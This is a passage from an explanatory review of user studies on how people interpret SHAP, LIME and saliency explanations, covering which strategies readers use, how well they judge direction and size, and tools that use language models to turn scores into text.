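| Remembered wine | Alcohol, sulphates | Seen | Distance d | Weight if α = 29 | Weight if α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | 0.7, 0.6 | nine cases ago | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
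| Type 1 | 0.5, 0.4 | one case ago | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

An α of 29 is about the average that Rawshan and colleagues found for this strategy. At that value, the older but more similar wine has most of the weight, and the person answers "Type 2" with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.07), or about 77%. Someone less sensitive to differences, with an α of 5, would give more weight to the recent wine and answer "Type 2" only 33% of the time.

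The other strategies change what CoAX compares. For people who watch a fixed set of features, it selects the features whose values differ most clearly between the two classes in memory. For people who match bar patterns, it compares bar lengths and leaves out the feature values.

Adding up works differently. For each feature, CoAX recalls cases with a similar value of that feature and infers a direction y, which is +1 for Type 2 and −1 for Type 1. The probability of answering "Type 2" is then

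P = σ(ζ · Σ aᵣyᵣ)

where aᵣ is the unsigned score of feature r and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. The parameter ζ says how firmly the person acts on the total. At ζ = 0 the person guesses, and at high values even a small surplus on one side decides the answer.

Suppose the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the person remembers their directions as +, − and +. The total is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3. With a ζ of 2.8, the average in the experiment, P is σ(2.8 × 0.3), or 0.70. If the person misremembers the first direction, the total becomes −0.7 and P drops to 0.12. Misremembering the third direction only lowers P to 0.57. So misremembering a direction rarely matters unless the bar is long, in which case it can reverse the answer.

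Signed scores show the direction of each feature's influence, so a person can add up the bars without remembering anything. This is the main difference between signed and unsigned scores in CoAX.

Clipping removes every score on one side, so all the bars that remain support the same class. The students don't seem to have noticed this. Anyone who gives two visible bars opposite directions must be wrong about at least one. In the example, the directions after clipping would have to be all plus, which gives a P of 0.93, or all minus, which gives 0.07. A reader who knew this would need to be sure of the direction of only one bar. The tutorial in the larger experiment described the bars simply as levels of importance, so participants had little reason to suspect that they all supported the same class. Adding up still makes sense for someone who doesn't know this, because it combines several uncertain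 memories and gives the most weight to the longest bars.

### Which strategies matched the 335 participants?

Rawshan and colleagues inferred people's strategies from their answers, because asking them to explain their reasoning on each of 92 trials would have been impractical. For each session, they fitted each strategy's parameters to the person's answers, then chose the strategy with the best score on a standard measure of fit. About 14% of participants matched random answering best. The shares below exclude them, and the ranges cover the three datasets.

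| Strategy | Clipped scores visible | Signed scores visible | Signed scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 37–39% | 100% | 32–65% |
| Watching a fixed set of features | 22–35% | none | the rest |
| Recalling cases similar on the top features | 18–37% | none | none |
| Matching bar patterns | 3–7% | none | none |

Pattern matching, the clearest misuse of the scores, was rare. A bigger loss came from people who matched the fixed-set strategy, which ignores the scores. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that these participants relied too little on the explanations. On Adult Income, more people matched the strategy of recalling similar cases than the fixed-set strategy, perhaps because familiar features made it easier to see why a different feature mattered each time.

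Among people who saw clipped scores, those whose answers matched the adding-up strategy were the most accurate. They were significantly more accurate than the fixed-set group on all three datasets, but significantly more accurate than the other two groups only on the wine dataset. This ranking is partly circular, because a person whose answers follow the scores closely is more likely both to be right and to match the adding-up strategy.

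People who added up clipped scores did significantly worse on forests and wines than people who added up signed ones. Adding was the best strategy for clipped scores, so poor strategy choice doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy with them. People who added them still had to supply the directions from memory, after only ten training cases.

When people could no longer see the signed scores, between a third and two thirds of them kept adding up, presumably using the directions they remembered. The others matched the fixed-set strategy, as if they had never seen a score. Rawshan and colleagues report that those who kept adding up were more accurate, but the difference was not significant on any of the datasets. This fits the lack of clear evidence that signed scores had a lasting benefit.

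### How certain are the inferred strategies?

The 100% for signed scores depends on which strategies were compared, and Rawshan and colleagues don't specify them. When planning the experiment, they counted two strategies for people with signed scores, adding up and the fixed set. Their later analysis includes the fixed set only for the trials where the scores were hidden. If they compared adding up only with random guessing on the other trials, the 100% follows from the setup. They also mention another plausible strategy, recalling earlier cases with a similar pattern of signed bars, but didn't model it.

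The accuracy figures offer some independent support, since adding up the bars could explain the large advantage of signed bars on Forest Cover, while watching a few features could not. Simpler habits, such as following the longest bar, could also explain it. CoAX doesn't distinguish these habits from adding up, because it allows a person who adds up to consider as few as one bar.

The tutorial that Rawshan and colleagues used may also have steered people towards one method. The tutorial and screening question taught people to pick out the bars for one side, and they could easily go on to compare the two sides. A definition alone may have had a similar effect in an early trial for *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Researchers gave participants a detailed definition of signed scores for furniture prices. Several participants later said that they had "used the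 strategy provided by the instructions", although the instructions only defined the scores. The researchers shortened the definition for the final study.

For clipped scores, several strategies did compete, and 18 answers may not be enough to tell them apart. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend a check called model recovery. The researcher simulates people who use a known strategy, runs the fitting procedure on their answers, and counts how often the procedure identifies that strategy. In an example with five models of how people choose between slot machines, the procedure recovered the most complex model only 30% of the time when choices were noisy, even with 1,000 choices per simulated person. When random choice fitted best, the chance that the simulated person had chosen at random was 54%.

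Rawshan and colleagues report no such check. The 14% whose answers matched random answering may therefore include people who were trying hard but made many mistakes, or who reasoned in a way that was not on the list. The procedure also assigns one strategy to each whole session, so it would miss people who changed strategy halfway, as at least one student did. And a good match doesn't show what someone was thinking, just as accurate predictions didn't in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

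The comparison with other models is also mixed. Rawshan and colleagues tested CoAX against three ordinary machine-learning models, namely a decision tree, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the answers of the most similar past cases. All three learned from the same ten training cases as the participants. One measure is the probability each model gave to the answers participants chose, averaged on a logarithmic scale. With signed scores, this was 73% for CoAX and 65% for the neural network, the best of the other three. With clipped scores, it was 68% for CoAX and 55% for the best of the other three.

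These percentages favour flexible models, which can bend to fit almost any 18 answers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Rawshan and colleagues used to choose between strategies, corrects for this. Wilson and Collins give the formula as

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T

where L is the probability that the model gives to all of a person's answers together, k is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of answers. Lower is better. With 18 answers, every extra parameter costs 2.9 points.

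| Average BIC | No scores | Clipped scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Neural network | 27.7 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Decision tree | 27.7 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

With signed scores, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour model both have a lower (better) BIC than CoAX, although the paper prints CoAX's figure in bold as the best. However, CoAX's penalty may be too large. Working backwards from the published averages suggests that its BIC includes a penalty for about five parameters in this condition, while the appendix lists three for adding up. With three, its BIC would be about 20, the best of the models.

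A model that always gives each answer a 50% chance would score 25.0 by the same formula, since it has no parameters, which is slightly better than CoAX's average in every column. The BIC figures therefore don't show that CoAX captures how individuals reason. Its lead over the other models with clipped scores is also small.

The published parameters raise another doubt. For adding up, the number of features considered has an average of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 1.07. The search allowed only whole numbers from 1 to 4, and a standard deviation that large is impossible for such numbers with that average, so either the range or the standard deviation must be wrong. The standard deviation of ζ is 2.4 in a range from 0.1 to 5, which means most people's values lie near the ends of the range, and the average of 2.8 used in the worked example describes few of them.

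CoAX does better at reproducing the averages of whole groups. In every condition, its simulated participants scored within three percentage points of the real ones on Forest Cover and three to eight points below them on Adult Income. The Adult Income scores were probably too low because real people already know something about what goes with a high income, whereas CoAX starts with an empty memory. The match is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because Rawshan and colleagues had fitted the parameters to the same people's answers.

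### Experiments on simulated readers

Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to explore questions that would be expensive to study with people. They simulated 100 participants per condition on the wine and forest data and varied the number of training cases, the number of features and the explanation method. They present the results as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real user studies.

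The first simulation varied training from 1 to 13 cases. Accuracy without visible scores rose with training and then levelled off, but with signed scores on the screen it was high from the start and more training made no difference. This follows almost directly from how CoAX works, since its simulated readers are set up to add up the bars from the outset. The students had to discover through feedback that they should do this, so real beginners would probably improve over the first few cases.

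The second simulation varied the number of features from one to nine. With no scores visible, accuracy fell as features were added. Clipped scores made the drop smaller, and with signed scores accuracy rose. This last prediction is the most interesting, because it suggests that signed scores become more useful as cases become more complicated, but it is also the easiest to doubt. CoAX has no penalty for the effort of adding up more bars and doesn't make more mistakes as the chart gets longer, and the researchers had fitted it only to people who saw five features. A person faced with nine bars might lose track or look only at the longest two. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this by giving some people five signed bars and others nine.

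The third simulation compared SHAP and LIME with two methods for neural networks based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. Signed scores worked better than clipped ones for all four methods. SHAP and LIME gave similar results, but LIME's signed scores helped somewhat less, perhaps because they matched the model less closely. Input Gradients, the simpler of the two gradient methods, did worst. Unlike the scores from Integrated Gradients, the other gradient method, its scores need not add up to the change in the prediction. The simulated readers add up the scores, so any error in the total carries over into their answers. This comparison therefore mainly tests how well each method's scores sum to the model's answer. It doesn't measure whether people find one method's charts easier to read than another's.

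## Do readers get the direction right?

Many readers get the direction wrong, even when they see signed scores. When Collaris and colleagues tested SHAP charts for house prices, people correctly answered about 87% of the questions about which features counted most, but only about 44% of the questions about direction. The gap exaggerates how often people misread a sign, because most of the direction questions also required further reasoning. But in a smaller study by Jalali and colleagues, people with technical training also made many mistakes about direction. Stating the direction in words is easy and probably helps, although most of the evidence comes from asking people how understandable they find an explanation.

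### Three charts of the same scores

Collaris and colleagues recruited participants online and accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree. The first experiment had 267 participants and a follow-up had 279. The model predicted Boston house prices from 12 features, such as the crime rate, the number of rooms and pupils per teacher. Each participant saw one kind of chart for one house and another kind for a second house, and answered the same nine questions about each.

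The simplest of the three charts was a bar chart. For the loan applicant from the earlier sections, who scores 60 against a reference of 40, it would show income as a 35-point bar to the right of zero, debt as a 20-point bar to the left, and long employment as a 5-point bar to the right.

A waterfall plot lays the same bars end to end, starting from the reference output at the bottom. SHAP puts the contribution with the smallest absolute value lowest, so the loan chart would rise from 40 to 45 for employment, fall to 25 for debt and rise to 60 for income. A reader can follow the scores to the prediction, but has to check which way each bar runs to tell whether the feature raised or lowered the output, because the bars no longer start from a common line.

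A force plot puts all the bars in a single row. The bars that raise the prediction are on the left, those that lower it are on the right, and the two groups meet at the predicted value as if pushing against each other. In the loan example, income and employment would fill the stretch from 20 to 60, and debt the stretch from 60 to 80. The other two charts instead draw the positive bars to the right.

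### How well did people do?

Two of the nine questions were about ranking, for example which feature contributed most to the price. Four were about direction, and three were about adding scores up, for example what two features did to the price together.

Collaris and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which can be turned into approximate percentages. The coefficient for ranking questions with a bar chart is 1.94, and

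1 / (1 + e^−1.94) = 0.87

or 87% correct. For direction questions the coefficient drops by 2.18 to −0.24, which corresponds to 44%. The same calculation gives the other figures for the first experiment:

| | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up | 49% | 56% | 40% |

(These are estimates for a typical participant, averaged over the first and second charts, so the raw scores may differ by a few points.)

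A score of 44% is above chance. Several questions had many possible answers, so someone who guessed on all four direction questions would get fewer than one in four right. Most participants clearly understood something about direction.

Force plots did worst overall, and Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding them. The table supports this for ranking and adding up, but people read direction from force plots about as well as from bars. The researchers acknowledge that layout may partly explain the poor results, since the force plot was the only one of the three to run horizontally.

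The researchers had expected waterfall plots to help with adding up, because the design emphasises it. The difference from bar charts was not significant, though people did slightly better on both direction and adding up with a waterfall plot when it was the second chart they saw. The first experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized differences between charts, so it could easily have missed a small advantage. The study had no unsigned chart and no group without a chart, so we can't tell from it how much the signs themselves helped.

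### Why were the direction questions so hard?

Only one of the four direction questions was almost purely a test of reading signs. It listed four statements of the form "feature X has a positive impact on the predicted price" or "feature X has a negative impact", and asked participants to tick the two correct ones.

This question was harder than it sounds because an answer counted as correct only if the reader judged all four statements correctly. People answered the ranking questions correctly 87% of the time. If a reader judged each bar's direction correctly just as often, and mistakes on different bars were unrelated, they would get all four statements right only 57% of the time (0.87⁴). So a much lower score on direction than on ranking doesn't show that people misread individual signs more often than they misjudge ranks.

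Another question required readers to use both direction and rank, for instance to identify the second most important negative contributor. They had to ignore the positive bars and rank the negative ones. Someone who ranked all the bars together would choose wrongly even after reading every sign correctly.

Readers also had to pick which of four features would raise the predicted price if the model did not use them. The expected answer was the features with negative scores, since removing something that lowers the price should raise it. Someone who ticked the positive features may therefore have read the chart correctly but forgotten to reverse the signs.

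The expected answer isn't always correct, either. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, fever has a SHAP score of +1 for the patient with both symptoms, but removing it raises that patient's sickness score from 2 to 5. Collaris and colleagues don't report whether this happened for either house, so we can't tell whether they marked any correct answers as wrong.

The last question was what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to go up or down. They misunderstood what a SHAP score means rather than misreading its sign.

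At most 9% of participants got that question right, which lowers the average for direction. If the four questions together averaged 44%, the other three averaged between 56% and 59%. This estimate is rough, because the 44% applies to bar charts and the 91% to all participants, but it suggests that people got more than half of the other direction questions right. Collaris and colleagues repeated their analysis without the low-scoring question and the hardest question on adding up, and their main findings hardly changed.

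For that other question, participants had to choose a "minimal set" from all 12 features that would put the price above a given value. Many seem to have overlooked the word "minimal". If the researchers had also ignored it when scoring the answers, 52% of participants would have been right, about the same as on the other questions about adding up.

Rawshan and colleagues' participants did far better with signed bars, correctly predicting up to 94.7% of a model's outputs. But they had already passed a test on reading such bars and had practised with feedback. They could also make small mistakes and still answer correctly, because misreading one short bar rarely changes which side has the larger total. The people who judged house prices had no practice or feedback, and their charts covered 12 features instead of five. A lay user who opens a SHAP chart for the first time is probably in a similar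 position, though often without a university degree.

### Better layouts and more expertise made little difference

For the follow-up experiment, Collaris and colleagues changed two design choices they thought might confuse people. They reversed the waterfall plot so that it ran from top to bottom, and moved the positive bars in the force plot to the right. They left the bar chart unchanged.

The changes brought no clear improvement. In the regression that combines both experiments, the follow-up has a coefficient of −0.46 for ranking questions and a further +0.52 for direction questions. The two nearly cancel, so scores on direction questions were about the same as before. Ranking scores were also lower for the unchanged bar charts, so the drop probably reflects differences between the two groups of participants. The new force plot may have closed some of the gap with the other charts, but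 the effect was not significant.

Tools still differ in which way positive bars point, so a reader who has learned one chart can easily misread the next. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) showed people six kinds of explanation for the same loan decisions. Positive bars were orange and pointed left in its LIME charts, but were red and pointed right in its SHAP waterfall plots.

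Knowing more about AI didn't help people read the house-price charts. In the first experiment, self-reported AI knowledge had no significant effect. With both experiments combined, people who reported more knowledge found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower, which Collaris and colleagues don't explain. Experience with graphs made no clear difference, and people who enjoyed demanding mental work did better on some combinations of charts and questions but worse on others.

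For most participants, finding a chart informative went along with better scores. Participants found force plots less informative and scored lower with them, and the researchers estimate that the first partly caused the second.

### Do data scientists do better?

Jalali and colleagues tested 46 people who had experience in machine learning or data science, but most had no experience with explanation methods. The researchers randomly assigned 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP.

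The task again involved housing in Boston, but the model classified apartments as low, medium or high price. The researchers replaced the five feature names with codes from F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had tended to rely on what a name such as "crime rate" suggested instead of on the explanation. Collaris and colleagues kept the real names, so some of their participants may have got directions right because they already knew that crime lowers house prices.

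Participants studied one explained apartment from each class. They then saw two new apartments without explanations and answered questions about how the model would treat them. One of these questions asked how certain feature values affected the class probabilities, and tested whether people knew that a value pushed the model towards one class and away from another:

| | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" |
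|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (22 people) | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| LIME (24 people) | 10 | 8 | 6 |

(The paper gives the numbers for the last two columns, and the first column is what remains. Its average scores for this question don't quite match the counts, perhaps because each person answered it for both apartments.)

Fewer than a third of these technically trained people answered correctly. LIME readers did better than SHAP readers, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, and the groups' total scores for this part of the study did not differ significantly.

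Not all of the wrong answers are misreadings. Participants had to apply what they had learned from three charts to a fourth apartment that had no chart. Someone could read all three charts correctly and still be wrong if the same feature had a different effect for that apartment. Afterwards, most participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to judge a new case.

Direction is also harder to describe with three classes, because a feature that makes "medium" less likely could make "low", "high" or both more likely. The LIME charts showed that a value lowered the probability of the predicted class, but not which other class became more likely. The SHAP charts needed more bars to show this, and one participant found it "very demanding and tiring" to work out the effects on every class.

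Participants did better in an earlier part of the study, scoring fairly high with both methods. All three explained apartments in that part belonged to the low-price class, and the questions were about that class alone. Some participants still misjudged how well they were doing. Of the 20 people the researchers asked, 15 said they found the first of two test apartments harder than the second, but none of the 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

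### Confusing ranges and scales

LIME's ranges often confused readers. One chart might show an F1 between 0.26 and 0.36 as one reason an apartment was in the low-price class, and the next might show an F1 below 0.26 as one reason another apartment was in the same class. Both can be true, since two neighbouring ranges can count towards the same class, but a reader who expects a single rule for F1 may see a contradiction.

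One participant couldn't understand why two apartments in different classes had the same range for a feature. The researchers explained that other features can change the classification, and the participant accepted this but hadn't found it intuitive during the test.

The ranges also helped participants work out what the model would predict from F1 alone, which LIME readers got right more often than SHAP readers. A range shows roughly where an effect begins and ends. A SHAP chart gives the score for one exact value, and SHAP readers struggled to work out how high F1 had to be before it favoured a class.

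SHAP readers had trouble with scales instead. The software stretches each plot to fill the available space, so a bar representing two percentage points in one plot can be as long as a bar representing thirty in another. Eight participants said the changing scales had misled them. They saw long bars and assumed large effects in plots where every feature contributed very little. This is mainly an error about size, but it can also affect direction if a reader uses a long but trivial bar to decide which class a feature supports. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for all charts, which is easy to set up if the largest score is known in advance.

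They also recommend showing cases from both sides of a decision. In the last part of the study, participants saw explanations of apartments that the model had misclassified and of counterfactual cases, which are altered versions of a case that the model puts in another class. The share of correct predictions rose from 34% to 52% for SHAP and from 42% to 65% for LIME. Some of this gain must be due to practice, because participants answered the same questions about the same two apartments as before, and no comparison group repeated the questions without seeing the extra explanations. Still, people may learn a feature's direction more easily when they have seen it push predictions both ways.

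### Stating the direction in words

Readers of a standard chart have to translate a colour or a side into "raises" or "lowers", and then work out what the feature raises or lowers. Hadash and colleagues tried to remove these steps with the positive framing and labels described in the first section, such as "+5% eligibility".

Both changes helped, but Hadash and colleagues write that participants "evaluated the understandability" of the explanations, which suggests that people rated them instead of answering questions with right and wrong answers. Hase and Bansal's results already gave reason to distrust such ratings. In the house-price study, people who found a chart more informative tended to score better, but people with more AI knowledge found the charts more informative and scored worse.

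Labels are more widely useful than framing. A loan applicant almost always wants approval, so the favourable outcome is obvious. But a seller wants a high predicted house price and a buyer wants a low one, so no single framing suits both. A label such as "raises the price by $4,000" works for either. Such a label would also have let readers answer the simplest of the direction questions that Collaris and colleagues asked, without having to interpret colours or sides.

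Hadash and colleagues built their ideas into a software package, ArgueView. According to its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, the package turns scores from a method such as LIME into a written explanation. The text follows Toulmin's model of argumentation, which separates a claim from the grounds that support it.

Kaufman and colleagues provide some evidence from several surveys of 818 people in total, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. After each loan decision, participants answered three questions about the model: what it had decided, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors were pushing it towards "yes" or "no".

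One of the six formats, the Ceteris-Paribus profile, has no signed scores. It has a curve for each feature showing how the output would change if only that feature changed, and readers have to infer the feature's effect from the curve. People understood the model significantly better when this format also included explicit values.

That result supports printing the information that readers need. It is weaker evidence for stating the direction in particular, because the researchers combined all three questions into one score. Their additions also stated the size of each effect and the model's answer, and one of the three questions asked for that answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people reading the answer off the screen.

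### Can a language model write the explanation?

Several recent projects use a language model to describe the scores in full sentences rather than short labels. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a Python package that sends a table of SHAP scores and a picture of the chart to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A developer can describe the features and choose whether the text is for general readers or experts. The package then displays the text beside the chart.

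Dwiyanti and colleagues tried adding text to charts explaining a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Participants found the charts with text more understandable than charts alone, but there were only seven of them. The study measured perceived understandability through a questionnaire and interviews, so we don't know whether the text helped anyone get a direction right.

In one of their examples, a language model described a direction that the chart didn't show. The chart showed the average importance of each blood test to the predictive model, with longer bars for more influence. The text named the most important one, an enzyme called AST, and added that "high levels might indicate liver damage". This is reasonable medical advice, but importance alone doesn't show whether high AST raised or lowered the model's predictions, so a reader can't tell whether the sentence describes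 the model or repeats general medical knowledge. If the predictive model had learned the opposite relationship by mistake, the text could hide the error. This can also happen with signed scores, as Pratama and Tseng's business loan case showed.

GPT-4o also sometimes confused two labels on SHAP's waterfall plot, E[f(X)], which marks the reference output, and f(x), which marks the prediction for the case. In the loan example, it might tell the applicant that she scored 40 against a reference of 60, when she scored 60 against a reference of 40. The overall message would then be backwards even if every bar had the right sign. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both symbols to the prompt to prevent this. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, but developers should still check for them.

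*How good is my story?* (2024) checked written explanations automatically, using a language model to extract the rank and sign that each one gave to every feature and then comparing these with the original SHAP scores. The check flagged eight of 60 explanations. Seven contained a real mistake or were too ambiguous to establish a rank or sign, and one was a false alarm. The error rate was therefore about 12%, but this includes problems with ranks, so the rate for signs alone may be lower.

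To test whether the check could detect errors, the researchers shuffled the SHAP scores among the features before the explanations were written. The check flagged all the resulting texts. This was a fairly easy test, because shuffling usually introduces several errors at once, and a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text could be harder to spot.

Leaving out the direction is a different problem from getting it wrong. *Explingo* (2024) uses a language model to grade explanations, and counts a text as accurate only if all the values and directions it mentions are correct. A text can pass this test without mentioning every feature, so there is a separate grade for completeness. The language model regularly failed to detect missing directions when it used the first version of the completeness prompt. A sentence such as "debt played a major role" could be graded as complete, although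 it gives an applicant no more information than an unsigned score.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses such checks to correct the text. One language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from a draft, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. If a sign is wrong, another language model looks up the correct one and gives specific feedback for the next draft. Errors can therefore enter only when the first model misreads the draft or the revision goes wrong.

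All of these checks measure whether the text matches the scores, not whether a reader understands the direction better from a paragraph than from a chart. The next section covers Rago and colleagues' comparison of text and charts for their cancer-risk calculator.

A developer doesn't need a language model just to state the direction. A few lines of ordinary code can turn a score of −20 into "debt lowered your score by 20 points", with no risk that assumptions about debt will reverse the sign. The developer still has to name the right outcome. If the bank's software scores the class "refuse" but the label says "approval", every direction will be wrong. Checking one case with a known answer is enough to find the mistake.

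## Do readers get the size right?

Most readers can find the largest score in an explanation. They are less reliable at judging how large a particular score is, and few can pick out the correct description of what the number measures.

In the loan example, a reader only has to find the longest bar to see that income counted most. To judge sizes, the reader also has to notice that 20 points for debt is a lot when the applicant passed the threshold by only 10. It is harder still to know what the numbers measure, since the 5 points for long employment, for example, are an average over the different orders in which features can be added, not the effect of any single change.

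### Finding the largest score

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Rago and colleagues report testing explanations of the cancer-risk calculator on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each person read about four fictitious patients, two at low risk and two at high risk. Two of the patients came with a SHAP chart, and the other two came with an explanation from Occlusion-1, the simpler method that resets one feature at a time to its reference value.

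Half of the participants saw the Occlusion-1 scores as a bar chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences. Every explanation gave the six largest scores.

After each patient, participants named the most important feature according to the explanation. Among the public, 72% were right for at least three of the four patients, compared with 86% of the students. The public figure excludes five people who got all four wrong, because the researchers used this question as an attention check. The question was easy, since the largest score is listed first in the published examples. Of the 28% of the public who still missed it at least twice, some were probably careless, and others may have named the symptom that worried them most instead of the one with the longest bar.

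A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* used a harder task. Its 280 participants, recruited online, worked with a model that predicts obesity from people's habits or one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Some saw LIME scores, as a chart or as text. Others saw if-then rules, examples of changes that would alter the prediction, or no explanation. They then ticked the features they thought the model had used, from a full list of 15 for obesity or 8 for reoffending. The researchers compared each person's ticks with the main features in the explanation:

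precision = ticked features that the explanation named / all ticked features

recall = ticked features that the explanation named / all features that the explanation named

If an explanation names five features and a reader ticks four of them plus three others, precision is 4/7 (0.57) and recall is 4/5 (0.8).

With LIME scores, median precision was above 0.5 for both models. It was 0.9 for people who read rules about obesity and about 0.3 for people without an explanation. So the scores helped, but many readers also ticked features that the explanation hadn't singled out. This wasn't always a mistake, because the LIME charts combined small scores in a bar called "Other features", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the model had used more than the named features.

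The format also made a difference, but only for the obesity model. People who read the LIME scores as text ticked more of the named features than people who saw them as a chart, but the chart raised people's confidence in their own predictions more. A designer who chose the format by asking people how confident they felt would therefore have picked the chart, even though people took in less from it.

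### Judging how large a score is

Explanations of text often show scores as colours, with stronger colours for more important words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how well people read such colours. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judges the sentiment of reviews. The scores were unsigned, so the shading showed only their size.

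The researchers assigned the shades at random, rather than taking them from a model, to separate the effect of a word's shade from that of its meaning. In a real explanation of a bad review, "terrible" would probably be dark red, so a reader could rate it highly because of the shade or because of what they already know about reviews.

Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings. In outline, it is

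perceived importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + person + sentence

Each f is a curve estimated from the ratings. The last two terms allow for people who rate generously and for sentences that attract high ratings. If people had read only the shades, every curve except f₁ would be flat.

Shade had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly read the scores. But other curves were not flat:

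- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than more neutral words with the same shade.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of sentiment may not be a misreading. Participants were asked what they thought, and some evidently didn't believe the shades. One saw that a full stop was red but gave it only a 3, unsure why a full stop would matter.

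The effect of word length is harder to attribute to readers' considered opinions. A longer word has a larger coloured box, and the extra red may make the word look more important. But long words also tend to carry more meaning than short ones such as "of", so readers' beliefs about language could produce a similar pattern.

A later experiment in the same paper helps to decide between these explanations. The researchers showed 60 new participants Integrated Gradients scores for a real sentiment model, displayed as ordinary shades, corrected shades or bars. The bars were separate from the text and gave long words no more space than short ones. Word length still affected ratings of the ordinary shades but had no effect on ratings of the bars. If the meaning of long words had caused the effect, it should have appeared with the bars too, so the coloured area was probably the cause.

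Bars did not remove most of the other effects. A word's rank within its sentence still affected its rating, in addition to the score itself. The researchers had expected bars to help with this, because readers can compare a bar with its fixed top and bottom, but people seem to judge scores against each other anyway. In the first experiment, one participant counted four shades in a sentence and rated a word 3 because its shade was the third darkest. The participant was judging rank instead of size, and people find rank easier to judge.

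The researchers corrected the shades using the curves from the first experiment, darkening words that people would underrate and lightening words that they would overrate. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time but changed how word length distorted them. Bars are simpler than corrected shades, and word length distorted ratings less with them.

### Do neighbouring words matter?

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the shade of one word changes how important the word beside it looks. Participants rated the importance of one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences to a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. The analysis covers 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw shades based on SHAP scores.

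The researchers added the difference in shade between a word and each of its neighbours to the statistical model, separating pairs that form a phrase, such as "New York", from pairs that don't, such as "York since". When the shades were random, a word's rating shifted towards the shade of the word on its left if both were in the same phrase, at least for moderately shaded words. A dark "New" would make "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a dark "since" would make "York" seem less important.

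These effects are weak. The test statistic was 581 for the word's own shade, but between 0.5 and 1.5 for the three neighbour effects that reached significance. Two of the three were barely significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and the paper tested many other terms. In the SHAP experiment, the effect within a phrase came from the word on the right instead of the left. Neighbours probably affect how people read a shade, but the direction of the effect isn't settled.

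The evidence on word length is much firmer. Word length affected ratings of coloured words in English reviews, in a German version with 25 participants, in an experiment with Integrated Gradients, and in both experiments by Jacovi and colleagues. Sentence length affected ratings in the first two experiments, but not with Integrated Gradients or with random shades on Wikipedia sentences. Sentiment affected ratings in the first experiment but had no clear effect in the Integrated Gradients experiment, which had fewer ratings for each display.

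Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should show scores word by word. With SHAP, a designer could add the signed scores of "New" and "York" and show one bar for the phrase without changing the total. Treating the phrase as one feature from the start could give a slightly different score. Adding unsigned scores can overstate a phrase's effect. If "New" has +3 and "York" has −3, the phrase has no overall effect, but its absolute scores add up to 6.

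None of these experiments used tables of features such as income and debt. Explanations for such tables are usually shown as bar charts, so the length of a feature's name shouldn't affect how important it looks. Readers probably still tend to judge by rank, and bars can mislead them if the scale changes from plot to plot, as it did for Jalali and colleagues' participants.

### Knowing what the number measures

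People did far worse when Rago and colleagues asked what the percentages in the cancer explanations meant. On a new page after each explanation, participants chose between four descriptions, which in simpler words were:

- the change in risk if the feature went back to its reference value (correct for Occlusion-1)
- the feature's importance relative to its reference value, over different combinations of the other features (correct for SHAP)
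- the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature
- the average risk for patients with the same value of the feature

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper reports odds, which can be converted to percentages by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. For example, the public's odds with SHAP were 0.46, and 0.46/1.46 is 32%.

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (9–38%) |
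| Medical students | 24% (11–47%) | 39% (28–52%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably above chance, and a direct comparison found no clear difference between the two methods in either group. The study was too small to show precisely how many people understood the SHAP percentages, but the intervals suggest fewer than half did.

These results look even worse given that the text above each Occlusion-1 explanation almost stated the correct option. It defined the percentage as the change in risk if the feature took its reference value and the others stayed the same. The SHAP charts also had a definition, but it was vaguer, describing the percentage as an "indicative importance".

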